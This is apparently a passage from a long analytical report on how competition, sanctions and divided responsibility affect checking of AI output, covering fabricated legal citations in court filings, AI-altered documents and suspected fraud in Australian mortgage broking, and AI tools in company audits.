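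The comparison is crude, because AI has made it much easier to file a lawsuit without a lawyer, which could have raised the first group's numbers for reasons that don't apply to the second. It also can't show whether competition has always led lawyers to check too little, because that would have raised their numbers in both years.

Lawyers who don't compete for clients make the same mistakes, so competition isn't necessary for the failure. In April 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina reprimanded a government lawyer for a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed defence lawyer, whose client had not chosen him on price, filed two AI-drafted briefs with invented quotations. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted briefs that government lawyers file, so we can't tell from these cases how often this happens.

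The large-firm cases don't fit an explanation based on thin margins either. Sullivan & Cromwell has valuable clients to lose, which should favour checking, and it had paid for training and a second review. The faulty document was an emergency motion. A tight deadline can leave too little time for checking, just as a race against another firm can, but this deadline came from the litigation and would have existed even if the firm had no competitors.

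Competition has a more plausible role at small practices. Low fees may leave a solo lawyer with too many cases and no assistant, and a market divided among many small firms leaves each with too few citations to check to justify an expensive database. In a court order, these effects of competition would appear only as a lack of time or a poor database subscription. To measure them, a researcher would need to compare the fees, caseloads and number of local rivals of the lawyers in Charlotin's list with those of a random sample of lawyers who file similar briefs.

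On present evidence, competition cannot explain the roughly 60% of US cases that involve self-represented people, and it isn't needed to explain the growth in the rest. It probably contributes to some of the errors at small firms, but nobody has measured how many.

### What a lawyer stands to lose

Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a money penalty above $1 in 158 of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The other 73% had no recorded money penalty, although some judges had yet to decide and others imposed a different punishment. Money penalties are also uncommon in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, where only one of the 15 US decisions involving lawyers from 14 to 26 January carries one, of $7,000. Most of the others ended in a warning, a referral to the bar, or an order to take some corrective step, or had nothing recorded.

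At the high end, the lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, owed $110,204. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports another large award to the lawyers who uncovered the false citations.

The checking rule from the one-firm calculation can show whether these sums are large enough to make checking worthwhile. Here it must treat the brief as a whole, because a court normally imposes one penalty for a brief, however many citations are wrong. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of a given kind of error. Confirming that the cases exist costs $3 each, or $60 for the brief. Reading them to see whether they support the argument costs $30 each, or $600. If either check catches 95% of the errors it looks for, it lowers the chance that the brief contains such an error from about 18% to 1%. The table gives the lowest chance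 of being caught at which each check pays for itself.

| Penalty | Example | Looking up the cases ($60) | Reading the cases ($600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Median where there is a dollar figure | 12% | Never pays |
| $10,000 | *Noland* | 3.5% | 35% |
| $15,000 | *Whiting v. City of Athens*, per lawyer, before fees | 2.3% | 23% |
| $39,000 | The New York award | 0.9% | 9% |
| $110,204 | *Couvrette*, two lawyers combined | 0.3% | 3.2% |

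Even the median penalty justifies looking up every case if courts or opponents catch more than about one bad brief in eight. A lawyer who cites a wholly invented case is therefore probably acting against their own interests, unless fakes are much harder to catch than they seem. But a lawyer who expected to lose only $3,000 would not spend $600 to read the cases, even if detection were certain.

These figures leave out most of the consequences lawyers fear. If a six-month suspension cost a lawyer $60,000 in profit, reading the cases would be worthwhile when the chance of being caught exceeded about 6%. The loss of clients after an incident and any effect on malpractice insurance are further reasons to read them.

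The largest penalties overstate what a lawyer can expect to lose by skipping a check, because they often also punish what the lawyer did afterwards. In *Couvrette*, the penalty for the false citations was $15,500, at $500 per fake case and $1,000 per fake quotation, and the opponents' legal fees made up the rest. The lawyer had deleted the fakes but left the legal claims they supported, which the judge called a "coverup". A lawyer who plans to confess as soon as they are caught can expect to lose much less, so part of these penalties deters lying rather than careless checking.

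### Appellate rulings and new duties in 2026

Federal appeals courts issued several opinions on fabricated citations in the first half of 2026, mostly applying existing duties.

| Case | What the briefs contained | Consequence | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February | 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements | $2,500 | The lawyer would probably have paid less if she had been candid |
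| *In re Nwaubani*, Fourth Circuit, March | Three nonexistent cases | Public admonishment | Citing a nonexistent case breaks conduct rules, whether or not AI produced it |
| *Whiting*, Sixth Circuit, March | More than two dozen fake citations and factual misstatements | $15,000 per lawyer, plus opponents' fees and double costs | Smaller fines have not worked |
| *Farris*, Sixth Circuit, April | Three invented quotations and two misstated holdings | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case | Tools from trusted legal publishers need checking too |
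| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June | Several nonexistent cases, and real ones grossly misrepresented | $2,500 and a six-month suspension for each of two lawyers | Repeatedly denying the problem makes the punishment worse |

In *Lnu*, unlicensed law graduates wrote the arguments and the attorneys did not vet the citations. In *Farris*, the lawyer relied on staff. Both opinions make it harder for a lawyer to blame others who worked on a filing, which gives the person who signs it more reason to check it.

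Some states are also writing the duty into their rules. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited," as UNC Law Library reports. According to Demir, California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address false output. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to confirm that the authorities they cite are real and accurate. Under a Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would vouch that none of its citations, quotations or holdings is made up.

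A special AI certificate adds little to lawyers' existing duties. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are warranted. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certificate and decided that the existing rules were enough. An explicit promise may still help by reminding hurried lawyers of their duty when they sign and by making careless lawyers easier to punish. Macintosh Zheng doubts that it will help people without lawyers, who will sign in good faith if they don't know that AI invents cases.

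### Why cases grew as sanctions rose

Greater use of AI could produce more false citations even if each user became more careful, so the growth in cases does not prove that sanctions fail. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations into each document and cited less familiar cases, which are harder to verify.

Better models have not solved the problem as fast as many people expected. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks. The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated or mismatched about 25% of citations. The rate fell to 1.23% in mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o but was 6.57% in GPT-5.1. The test ends in late 2025, so it does not cover the models that lawyers use now, and it counts only citations that fail to match a real case. At a 6.57% rate and a $3,000 penalty, reading all 20 cases would be worth the cost if the chance of being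 caught exceeded about 29%.

Greater scrutiny must also account for some of the rise. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and Westlaw has added a category for lawyers' use of AI to its index of American law. Scrutiny raises the number of reported cases at first, even if the greater risk of detection reduces errors later.

Several judges think sanctions are a weak deterrent. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from 2025, the court said that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough, and the court in *Whiting* said the same about smaller fines in 2026. But judges see only the lawyers whom the threat of sanctions failed to deter, so their impression is a biased guide to its effect on everyone else.

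The comparison with self-represented litigants is more informative because lawyers can lose their licence and their reputation, while someone without a lawyer often gets a warning. Fabricated-citation cases grew only slightly more slowly among lawyers than among self-represented litigants. The gap should have been much larger if the threat of punishment had made lawyers much more careful. Lawyers may have adopted AI faster, which would hide some of the deterrent effect, but there is little evidence here that the effect has been large.

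One likely reason is that penalties influence lawyers only through their own estimates of the risk. A lawyer who believes that a tool never invents cases sees no benefit in checking, whether the fine is $3,000 or $300,000. That explanation was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado court sanctioned a lawyer in 2025 and again in 2026, the second time for describing a district court decision as an appellate one. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had completed training that warned them about this problem. By 2026, many lawyers who get caught probably know that AI makes mistakes but don't expect one in the brief they are about to file.

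The growth therefore most likely reflects wider use of AI combined with penalties that have changed behaviour only modestly. More scrutiny adds to the count, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what share of false citations courts catch. A court could estimate that share by checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

### What automated checkers catch

Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on 390 short excerpts from a set of 1,300. Most of the set came from real appellate briefs, and the researchers had planted errors in half of those excerpts. The checkers had access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

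| Checker | Share of errors found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code, running Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

GPT-5 with search tools missed the fewest errors, but most of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed more errors but wasted less of the reviewer's time. Newer models are now available and may do better, but the typical excerpt contained only two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

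Claude Code could be useful even with its weaker record on missed errors. About one in four citations in the full set were bad, which is unusually high. If the tested excerpts had a similar share and each warning concerned a single citation, Claude Code's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of correct citations. In 10,000 citations with a 1% error rate, it would issue about 700 warnings and find 63 of the 100 errors. A lawyer who read only the flagged cases would spend about $21,000 instead of $300,000. With the losses assumed in the one-firm example, reading a flagged case would be worth about $128 to the firm, so the firm would do it voluntarily. Only about 0.4% of the unflagged citations would be wrong, so reading each one would be worth about $23 to everyone combined, less than the $30 it costs.

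This calculation assumes that a lawyer follows up every warning, including the ten in eleven that are false. It also depends on access to the records. The test included 132 genuine citations that a direct lookup on CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, flagged 66%. A solo lawyer or a person without a lawyer who relies on free databases may therefore get more false alarms from the same checker than a large firm that pays for Westlaw.

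Research tools made for lawyers are not a safe substitute. UNC Law Library and Demir both cite a 2025 study in which such tools gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of queries. Vendors have updated their products since then, and the figure is a rate per query, so it can't be used directly as an error rate for citations. But *Farris* shows that the problem persisted. The lawyer had used a Westlaw product, and the briefs attributed some made-up quotations and holdings to real cases.

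### Real cases that say something else

Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's list, or 42%, involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. Fabrication was still the most common problem through mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). But misdescribed cases are harder to catch, so their true share is probably higher than recorded. Even someone who reads the case may not be sure whether it was misdescribed, because lawyers have long disagreed about how broadly a precedent applies.

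AI systems often make this mistake when no good authority is available. Demir gave ten models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose which of several holdings the court had cited. In 1,670 items, Demir removed the right answer and made "none of these" correct. The six models that generate text picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The other four, "decision models" that give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, did so in 30% to 61%. The most cautious of them also rejected the right holding in 26% of the items that had one. All six text models used little or no extended reasoning, and most were cheap versions, so leading models might do better.

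When Demir accepted an answer only if a decision model agreed with the best text model, the number of wrong citations fell by half. A person reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed. Decision models are cheap enough to run on every citation in a brief.

Liu and colleagues' results on detection are more encouraging. GPT-5 with search tools found 83% of the misdescribed cases and 95% of the altered quotations. It did worst on wrong page references, finding only 53%, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. However, Liu and colleagues created many of the misdescriptions by changing the meaning of a sentence in a real brief, and these changes may be easier to spot than a lawyer's plausible overstatement.

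*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware ruling from November 2026 about a lawyer who learned that quotations in a brief were fabricated. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, removed the quotation marks but left the more serious error, a false account of the cases, and had to pay $2,500. A program that checked only whether the cited cases exist would have passed both versions of the brief. As such programs spread, fabricated cases should become rarer, but that will be weak evidence that lawyers are reading the cases they cite.

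## Mortgage broking

A loan application has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who looks for fabricated citations in a court filing. The borrower, the broker and the lender all gain if the loan goes ahead, so several people can handle a false income figure without any of them having a strong reason to question it.

### Two firms that can each rely on the other

Brokers arrange most home loans in Australia, where the largest recent case arose. Martin (2026), in *ASIC targets referrers and banker incentives in lending review*, reports that brokers' share of new lending reached a record 81.6% in the June quarter. Australia had 24,116 brokers in 2025, 9.1% more than a year earlier. As in Canada, the lender pays the broker's commission, most of it at settlement, when the loan money changes hands, so a broker who spots a forged payslip and stops the application loses the commission.

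Lenders, in turn, depend on brokers. If a buyer has to confirm finance by Friday, the broker has reason to send the file to a lender known for quick decisions. A lender that adds a day of checking may lose those files, just as a careful broker loses out to faster ones.

A broker and a lender can both check the same payslip, and two checks would catch more forgeries than one. Suppose that 1% of files contain a forged payslip, that confirming the income with the employer costs A$50 and exposes 90% of forgeries, and that each undetected forgery costs the lender A$10,000 on average. If brokers check nothing, the lender's check is worth 0.01 × 0.90 × A$10,000 = A$90, which is more than it costs, so the lender should do it. If brokers have already checked every file, only 0.1% still contain a forgery, and the lender's check is worth A$9, which is less than it costs.

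The lender will skip the check once it believes brokers run it on about half of their files. If brokers in fact check nothing, the lender loses A$100 a file, compared with A$60 if it had paid for the check.

The broker has even less reason to check, because finding a forgery means losing the commission. With a commission of A$3,600 and a lender that checks nothing, the A$50 check pays for the broker only if p × L, the expected loss from an uncaught forgery, exceeds about A$9,200. If investigators trace one forgery in 20 back to the broker, getting caught must cost the broker at least about A$183,000, which probably means losing the business. If they trace one in five, about A$46,000 is enough.

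Australian law requires brokers to verify a client's finances themselves, not leave it to the lender. Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group says in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* (Martin, 2026) that handing over a document "doesn't discharge that responsibility". Specialist Finance Group is an aggregator, a company that gives brokers access to many lenders and supervises some of the brokers' work. Christa Malkin of AFG, another aggregator, worries that brokers assume the lender's technology will catch everything. Lenders could just as easily assume that brokers have already caught any problems.

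### Where AI enters a loan file

AI can now do part of the work at almost every step from the borrower's first call to the lender's decision. The mistakes differ by step, and so do the records that would expose them.

| Step | What AI can do | A mistake it can make | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Copy figures from payslips and bank statements into the application | Misread a digit | The original document |
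| Answering policy questions | Tell the broker whether a lender accepts casual earnings or a gifted deposit | Give last year's rule | The lender's current policy |
| Calculating income | Average overtime and sort bank deposits into income and other money | Count a transfer from the borrower's own savings as income | The account that sent the money |
| Writing compliance notes | Summarise the borrower's needs and why the loan suits them | Describe a conversation or a check that never happened | A call recording, or the borrower |
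| Underwriting, the lender's decision on the risk | Flag suspicious documents and recommend approval or refusal | Pass a forged payslip | The employer's or tax office's records |

A wrong compliance note does a different kind of damage from the other mistakes because a regulator may later use the note to decide whether the broker checked the borrower's income. The income itself is unchanged, but a note that describes a check nobody made lowers p, the chance that an error has consequences for the broker.

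Automated underwriting is much older than language models. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that guarantee most new US mortgages, have long used software to decide which loans they will accept. Separate rules now cover automated valuations and lenders' governance of AI.

### The suspected A$1 billion at Commonwealth Bank

In February 2026 the *Australian Financial Review* reported that Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest home lender, had gone to the police and the corporate regulator over about A$1 billion of home loans that borrowers may have obtained by fraud. Information Age's *AI heist CBA calls police over 1b loan fraud* says the matter began in 2025, when two whistleblowers complained to the bank, accusing a mortgage broker and a lender in its private banking division of forging income statements.

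Press reports said that AI had produced some of the false documents, but neither the bank nor the authorities had disclosed how anyone used it, according to Information Age. The A$1 billion figure also comes from the press. In March, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, told a parliamentary committee that it was making inquiries. CBA had released no details at that point, according to The Adviser's *ASIC confirms it is investigating CBA loan fraud*. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told the committee that the number of fraudulent applications had until then been fairly immaterial.

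Mortgage Professional America's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud* puts CBA's home loans at more than A$611 billion, so the suspect loans are about 0.16% of the total. A CBA spokesperson said criminals were attempting fraud across the industry, through both brokers and referrers. Referrers, such as estate agents and accountants, send customers to a bank for a commission but, unlike brokers, don't prepare the application.

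A follow-up in the same newspaper, *CBA refers brokers, accountants to police over massive loan fraud* (2026), relied mostly on anonymous sources. They said CBA had referred two brokers and several accountants to the police. The accountants had allegedly supplied false income statements to brokers while collecting commissions through the bank's referral programme. There were signs that some brokers had passed fraudulent paperwork through referrers to protect their licences. If so, the threat of losing a licence led those brokers to move the fraud to another channel rather than stop it.

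The same report says that the loans are secured by property and that borrowers are repaying them. The bank therefore loses little and doesn't see the missed payments that would usually alert it to a problem. Much of the harm may fall on others, for example if criminals use the loans to launder money, and a lender that counts only its own losses will check too little for that kind of fraud.

### What AUSTRAC found

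AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that tracks financial crime, reported in August on Operation Claw, a joint analysis of data from ten major banks. Its report, *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*, describes potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect loans, mostly for property in Sydney. The applications involved inflated incomes, misdescribed jobs and businesses that investigators could not verify. The same brokers, accountants and law firms appeared repeatedly.

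This is better evidence than the February reports because it comes from the banks' data, though AUSTRAC still calls the fraud suspected. The agency found no evidence of widespread money laundering, and its statement does not mention AI. Martin (2026), in *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity*, reports that the authorities referred hundreds of brokers, lawyers, accountants and others to police, tax officials and ASIC for investigation. A referral does not establish guilt. The Finance Brokers Association of Australia (FBAA) replied that only a tiny share of brokers were involved.

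Operation Claw also showed why careful checking inside one bank may not be enough. An accountant who signs three suspicious income statements at each of ten banks looks unremarkable to each bank, and only someone who combines the banks' data can see all thirty.

In September ASIC announced a review of lender conduct, to begin between January and March 2027. It will probably cover how lenders oversee brokers, how they use referrers, and what happened after banks changed bonuses for their own loan staff in 2024. The review would therefore look at both sides of the divided responsibility for checking.

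Tchetchenian (2026), in *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges*, reports that police have charged 35 people over the alleged Penthouse Syndicate, including people from banking, broking, law and property. Nobody has publicly linked the syndicate to CBA's A$1 billion, so the charges are not evidence about CBA's loans.

Fraud of this kind was possible without AI. *Opening statement by ASIC Acting Chair Peter Kell* (2017) describes the Myra Home Loans case, in which false documents supported A$170 million of loan applications. A court sentenced one man to five years in prison, and prosecutors charged a CBA officer after the same investigation. AI may have made forgery easier and more convincing, but the 2026 cases mainly involve forged input and organised fraud, not brokers who passed on their own software's mistakes. More time would not stop a broker from helping with a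 forgery, because that broker isn't skipping a check to save time.

### Banks and brokers blame each other

In November the heads of three large banks gave a parliamentary committee different accounts of brokers' role in fraud. Nuno Matos of ANZ said most of the fraud his bank's review had identified came through brokers, and only about two cases had a connection inside the bank. But he also said it was mostly "not possible to say" whether the broker, the customer or someone else had faked the documents (Ell, 2026, *Major bank CEOs throw brokers under the bus for growing fraud problem*). Westpac's Anthony Miller named collusion by brokers as an emerging risk. CBA's Matt Comyn declined to single brokers out.

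Leo Gagic, who runs the FBAA, answered that a count of cases means little without the number of loans in each channel. Ell (2026) reports the exchange in *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*. The arithmetic supports Gagic. If broker loans and direct bank loans were equally likely to be fraudulent, brokers would account for about 82% of the fraud because they write about 82% of the loans.

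"Most" could mean almost any share above half. If 60% of fraudulent loans came through brokers, a broker's loan would be a third as likely to be fraudulent as a direct one. If 95% did, it would be more than four times as likely. ANZ's own share of broker loans may also differ from the national figure, and the suspect loans may date from years when brokers had less of the market. Matos's statement could therefore be true whether brokers are the safer channel or the riskier one.

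Each side has a commercial interest in the answer. *Broker share ticks up at ANZ*, in The Adviser, reports that ANZ plans to increase the number of lenders in its branches by 50% over five years. The bank would gain if borrowers trusted brokers less. Brokers hold most of the market and want to keep it. A bank could largely settle the matter by publishing the fraud rate in each channel for loans of the same age and type.

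### How common are AI-made loan documents?

The most quoted figure comes from OurTop10, which surveyed 1,018 Australians and found that 18% (about 183 people) reported using AI for mortgage documents. About 10% of respondents named bank statements, more than any other type of document. If the sample was random, the margin of error on the 18% is only about 2.4 percentage points, but the figure has more serious problems than sampling error.

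The answer covers too many different activities. Malkin points out that it could mean tidying up a cover letter or inventing a bank statement. The answer also doesn't show whether the altered document misled anyone, whether a broker handled it, or whether the borrower got the loan. Gagic said in *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered* (Martin, 2026) that the FBAA could not verify the figure, though it fitted what brokers were reporting. The other main association, the Mortgage and Finance Association of Australia, said its research does not measure any rise in AI-altered documents.

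Other figures have similar limits. Fortiro, a company that sells fraud detection, says 7% of the documents it sees show signs of fraud, but its customers may send it their most suspicious documents, and a sign of fraud is not proof. *ATO data sharing in CDR is key to fighting fraud, majors say* (Barnes, 2026) cites research by the credit bureau Equifax in which almost three-quarters of brokers reported being affected by scams or fraud in the year to September 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. That research combines scams with fraud and counts brokers instead of loans. Together, the figures make it likely that forged documents are a growing nuisance, but they don't show how many loans depend on them.

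### Mistakes by the broker's own AI

There is much less evidence on the errors that brokers introduce themselves. In the United States, two compliance trainers told a webinar in April 2026 that loan originators were using AI to calculate income and meet turnaround times. They warned that firms were adopting the tools faster than their compliance systems could support (National Mortgage Professional, *Mortgage AI Boom Creates Compliance Gaps, Liability Risks For Lenders*, 2026). The trainers stressed that an originator is liable for a wrong figure whether or not AI produced it, and that small brokerages without compliance staff find this hardest to manage.

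Mortgage Professional America's *Relying on AI chatbots for answers is a growing danger* reports a related warning from Valerie Saunders of the National Association of Mortgage Brokers, who worries that brokers get wrong answers when they ask chatbots about lending rules. These concerns are reasonable and come from people who know the work, but those people also offer training, and neither article includes an error rate or an example of a loan that went wrong.

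The link to turnaround times is the most relevant to competition, because it suggests that some originators use AI to meet deadlines. It doesn't show that they check less as a result. An originator who saves an hour on income calculations could use that hour for more review or to take on another client.

The Australian debate has concentrated on documents that clients supply rather than on mistakes in the output of brokers' own AI. Malkin's concern about lenders' technology comes closest to the latter, but it is about brokers trusting an AI checker.

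A shortage of public cases would be weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Judges publish orders about fabricated citations, but loan files stay private, and an overstated income may never be discovered if the borrower keeps paying. A lender could measure the problem by recalculating income from the original documents in a random sample of files. It would need to record whether each error came from a false document or from software misreading a genuine one.

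### What happened before AI

Older US studies measured what happened when lenders had less reason to check, or skipped the documents. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used a rule of thumb among investors in subprime loans that made loans easier for lenders to sell if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. Borrowers just above and just below 620 were almost equally risky on paper, so their loans should have performed about equally well if lenders had screened both groups equally.

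Instead, the loans that were easier to sell defaulted about 10% to 25% more often. The effect appeared in loans with little documentation, where a lender had to make an effort to learn about the borrower. Lenders probably made less effort when they expected someone else to bear the loss. This is good evidence that passing on risk weakens checking, but it isn't evidence about the number of rivals, since the same lenders worked on both sides of the line.

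Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, studied loans that a major US mortgage bank made between 2004 and 2008. They found that borrowers who came through brokers fell behind on payments more often than those who came directly to the bank. More than three-quarters of that gap came from characteristics the bank could see, such as the type of loan and the borrower's credit record. Brokers had mostly brought in borrowers who were visibly riskier, as Allen and colleagues also found in Canada.

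For loans with little documentation, by contrast, more than half of the gap with fully documented loans remained after the same kind of adjustment. Jiang and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to false information. Lack of documentation therefore seems to have been a bigger source of hidden risk than using a broker. A lender worried about false incomes would learn more by asking everyone for proof of income than by avoiding brokers.

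Speed is not necessarily a sign of poor checking either. *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2019) examined US lenders that took applications mostly online. After adjustment for differences in loans and borrowers, these lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others, and their loans did not default more often. Among government-insured loans, their default rate was about 25% lower. Online borrowers might have been safer in ways the data did not capture, and the study predates generative AI. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that faster lenders must be careless. Lenders can work faster without dropping any checks if they save the time by moving less paper between desks.

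Lenders may still check applicants even when someone else guarantees the loan. Bosshardt, Kakhbod and Kermani (2023), in *The Value of Intermediaries for GSE Loans*, studied mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had guaranteed. Lenders refused some applicants whom the automated systems accepted, and did so more often when the applicant looked risky. The interest rates they charged also predicted defaults that credit scores, deposits and debts did not, which suggests they had learned something extra about the borrower. They had a reason to check, because Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can force a lender to buy back a loan if the underwriting contained errors.

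The strength of that threat seems to matter. Loans from nonbanks, which are lenders that don't take deposits, defaulted at more than 1.5 times the rate of loans from banks. In Bosshardt and colleagues' model, the difference comes from nonbanks expecting to lose less from each default, not from worse screening skills. A bank has other business to protect, while a nonbank that only makes mortgages can go bankrupt and leave its liabilities behind. Banks have had to buy back 1.08% of the 2007 loans they delivered to Freddie Mac, compared with 0.65% for nonbanks, perhaps because many nonbanks had failed by the time they were asked to buy loans back.

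In the same model, however, most borrowers would pay lower interest rates if lenders simply applied the automated rules and competed on price, because lenders that use their own judgement also add a markup. Some risky-looking borrowers would lose out, because lenders would no longer do the extra screening that identifies those who are safer than they appear.

### Asking the bank, the employer or the tax office

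Source verification guards against forged payslips by bypassing the person who supplied them. With open banking, the borrower authorises their bank to send account data straight to the lender. Employment verification services confirm the borrower's job and salary with the employer or its payroll provider. Tax data show the income the borrower declared, and US lenders can already obtain tax transcripts with the borrower's consent.

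Australia's largest banks asked a Senate committee in July for similar access to tax office data. Damian MacRae of Westpac told the senators that banks' problem was verification, not decisions, and that tax data would reduce fraud and the time spent on each application. The government had already pledged A$62 million in the May budget to extend this data sharing, according to AAP's *Fraud, job cuts and productivity AI under microscope* (2026).

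The cost of a source check includes the data provider's fee, staff time to obtain consent and resolve mismatches, and the applications that borrowers abandon. Whether the check is worth this cost depends on how common fraud is. Suppose that 0.16% of files contain a false income, in line with the suspect share of CBA's loans, and that a check again costs A$50 and catches 90% of them. Checking every file then benefits all parties combined only if each fraudulent loan does more than about A$35,000 of harm. At A$5 a check, this threshold falls to about A$3,500.

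The share of incomes that are false is probably higher than one bank suspects, which makes checking more worthwhile. But each false income could do little harm if the borrower repays and nobody uses the loan to launder money. A lender might therefore start with files where fraud is more likely, such as those from self-employed borrowers or from an accountant whose name keeps recurring.

Few borrowers share their data so far. About 1.3 million Australians, roughly one in twenty, use the scheme behind open banking, and MacRae called take-up extremely low. A borrower with a forged bank statement is the least likely to volunteer their data, so an optional check may miss the people lenders most need to catch. If one lender required the check, those borrowers could still go to a rival that didn't.

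Genuine data can also mislead. Buchanan has seen would-be fraudsters subscribe to payroll software to produce real-looking payslips. Other borrowers arrange for someone to pay them a "salary" for a few months. Because those payments really happened, bank data alone would confirm the deposits and their dates. Catching the deception requires comparing the bank data with tax records, or having a person ask what the employer does and why the job started just before the application.

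Source verification doesn't correct mistakes in the calculation. If AI counts a transfer from the borrower's savings as income, it can make the same mistake with a direct feed from the bank, because the feed will include the same transfer. Lenders that replace documents with data feeds should see fewer forgeries, but they will still need to check how their tools interpret the data.

A lender is also better protected if it receives the data directly than if it accepts the broker's word that the check took place, because a broker who is helping the borrower cheat can ignore a mismatch.

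### Competition, fraud or divided responsibility

Organised fraud best explains how most of the suspect Australian loans began. It accounts for the false businesses, the repeated appearance of the same accountants and the alleged help from insiders, none of which requires brokers to be short of time or money. AI may have added to the volume by making forgery easier, but nobody has published a count that separates AI-made documents from older kinds of forgery.

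Divided responsibility better explains why so many applications could get through. Brokers could leave detection to lenders, lenders could rely on brokers' legal duties, and no bank could see what an accountant had sent to the other nine. When borrowers kept paying, the banks had little financial reason to check their applications again. The older studies also support this explanation. They found that lenders checked less when they could pass losses to someone else, and that hidden risk was tied more to missing documentation than to the use of brokers.

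Competition may have made this worse. Lenders that want brokers' business have a reason to demand less proof and answer quickly. The growing number of brokers could also contribute. Daniel Green, who runs a Queensland brokerage, blames part of the fraud problem on inexperienced brokers who lack supervision. In New York's emissions market, the newest garages responded most strongly to nearby rivals. But none of the Australian evidence compares brokers with many rivals to brokers with few, and the alleged frauds also involve bank staff and referrers.

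ASIC could learn more from its review if it collected turnaround times along with fraud rates. It could then source-check a random sample of approved loans from fast and slow lenders, matched by type of borrower. If falsely stated incomes were just as common at the slow lenders, pressure to approve loans quickly would be a poor explanation for the fraud.

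## Company audits

Company audits offer the best record of checking in any of the three markets, because audit regulators inspect finished files every year and publish what they find. Brokers' loan files stay private, so outsiders can only guess how carefully brokers check them. The audit market is also hard to judge, because some of its features should weaken checking and others should protect it.

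Investors rely on an auditor's opinion, but the audited company pays for it, so managers who want flattering accounts may look for a lenient auditor, much as bond issuers look for a lenient rating agency. However, a large company has few firms to choose from. Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. A company also appoints its auditor before the work begins, so the auditor can spend an extra day checking without losing the fee to a rival, whereas two brokers racing each other are tempted to skip a check. Reporting deadlines can still put auditors under time pressure.

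In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firms with the most listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors pick parts of finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) does similar work in the UK. Both look for missing work, so a firm can be faulted for skipping a check even if the accounts were right.

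Inspections can give an audit firm a reason to run tests it would otherwise skip. Suppose that testing a company's estimate of its bad debts costs $20,000. The estimate has a 2% chance of being badly wrong, the test would catch 80% of such errors, and an uncaught error has a 25% chance of costing the firm $2 million. The test is worth 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.25 × $2,000,000 = $8,000 to the firm, so the firm would skip it. Now add a 5% chance that inspectors review this part of the file. If a published failing would cost the firm more than $240,000 in repair work and lost tenders, the test is worth running. This extra incentive doesn't shrink when AI makes errors rarer, because inspectors can fault the firm for skipping the test even if the estimate was right.

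### What AI does in an audit

Auditors have long used software to search ledgers. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that in 2024 the six largest UK firms were starting to use machine learning to scan every journal entry or sale for unusual patterns. They used generative AI mostly as a chatbot to help staff with their work. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* reports that by July 2026 some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results.

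Scanning every invoice can be a big improvement on sampling. Suppose a company has 200,000 invoices, of which 100 are fake. An auditor who reads 60 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one fake. A tool that scans them all and flags 30% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine invoices would produce about 2,030 flags, only 30 of them correct. An auditor who reads 60 of the flagged invoices at random has about a 59% chance of seeing at least one fake. The gain depends on somebody following up the flags, even though nearly all of them are false alarms.

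Other tools read documents. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of a tool that searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. Even if the tool works correctly, an auditor might mistake its output for a summary of the whole contract and miss a promise that should appear in the accounts as a liability.

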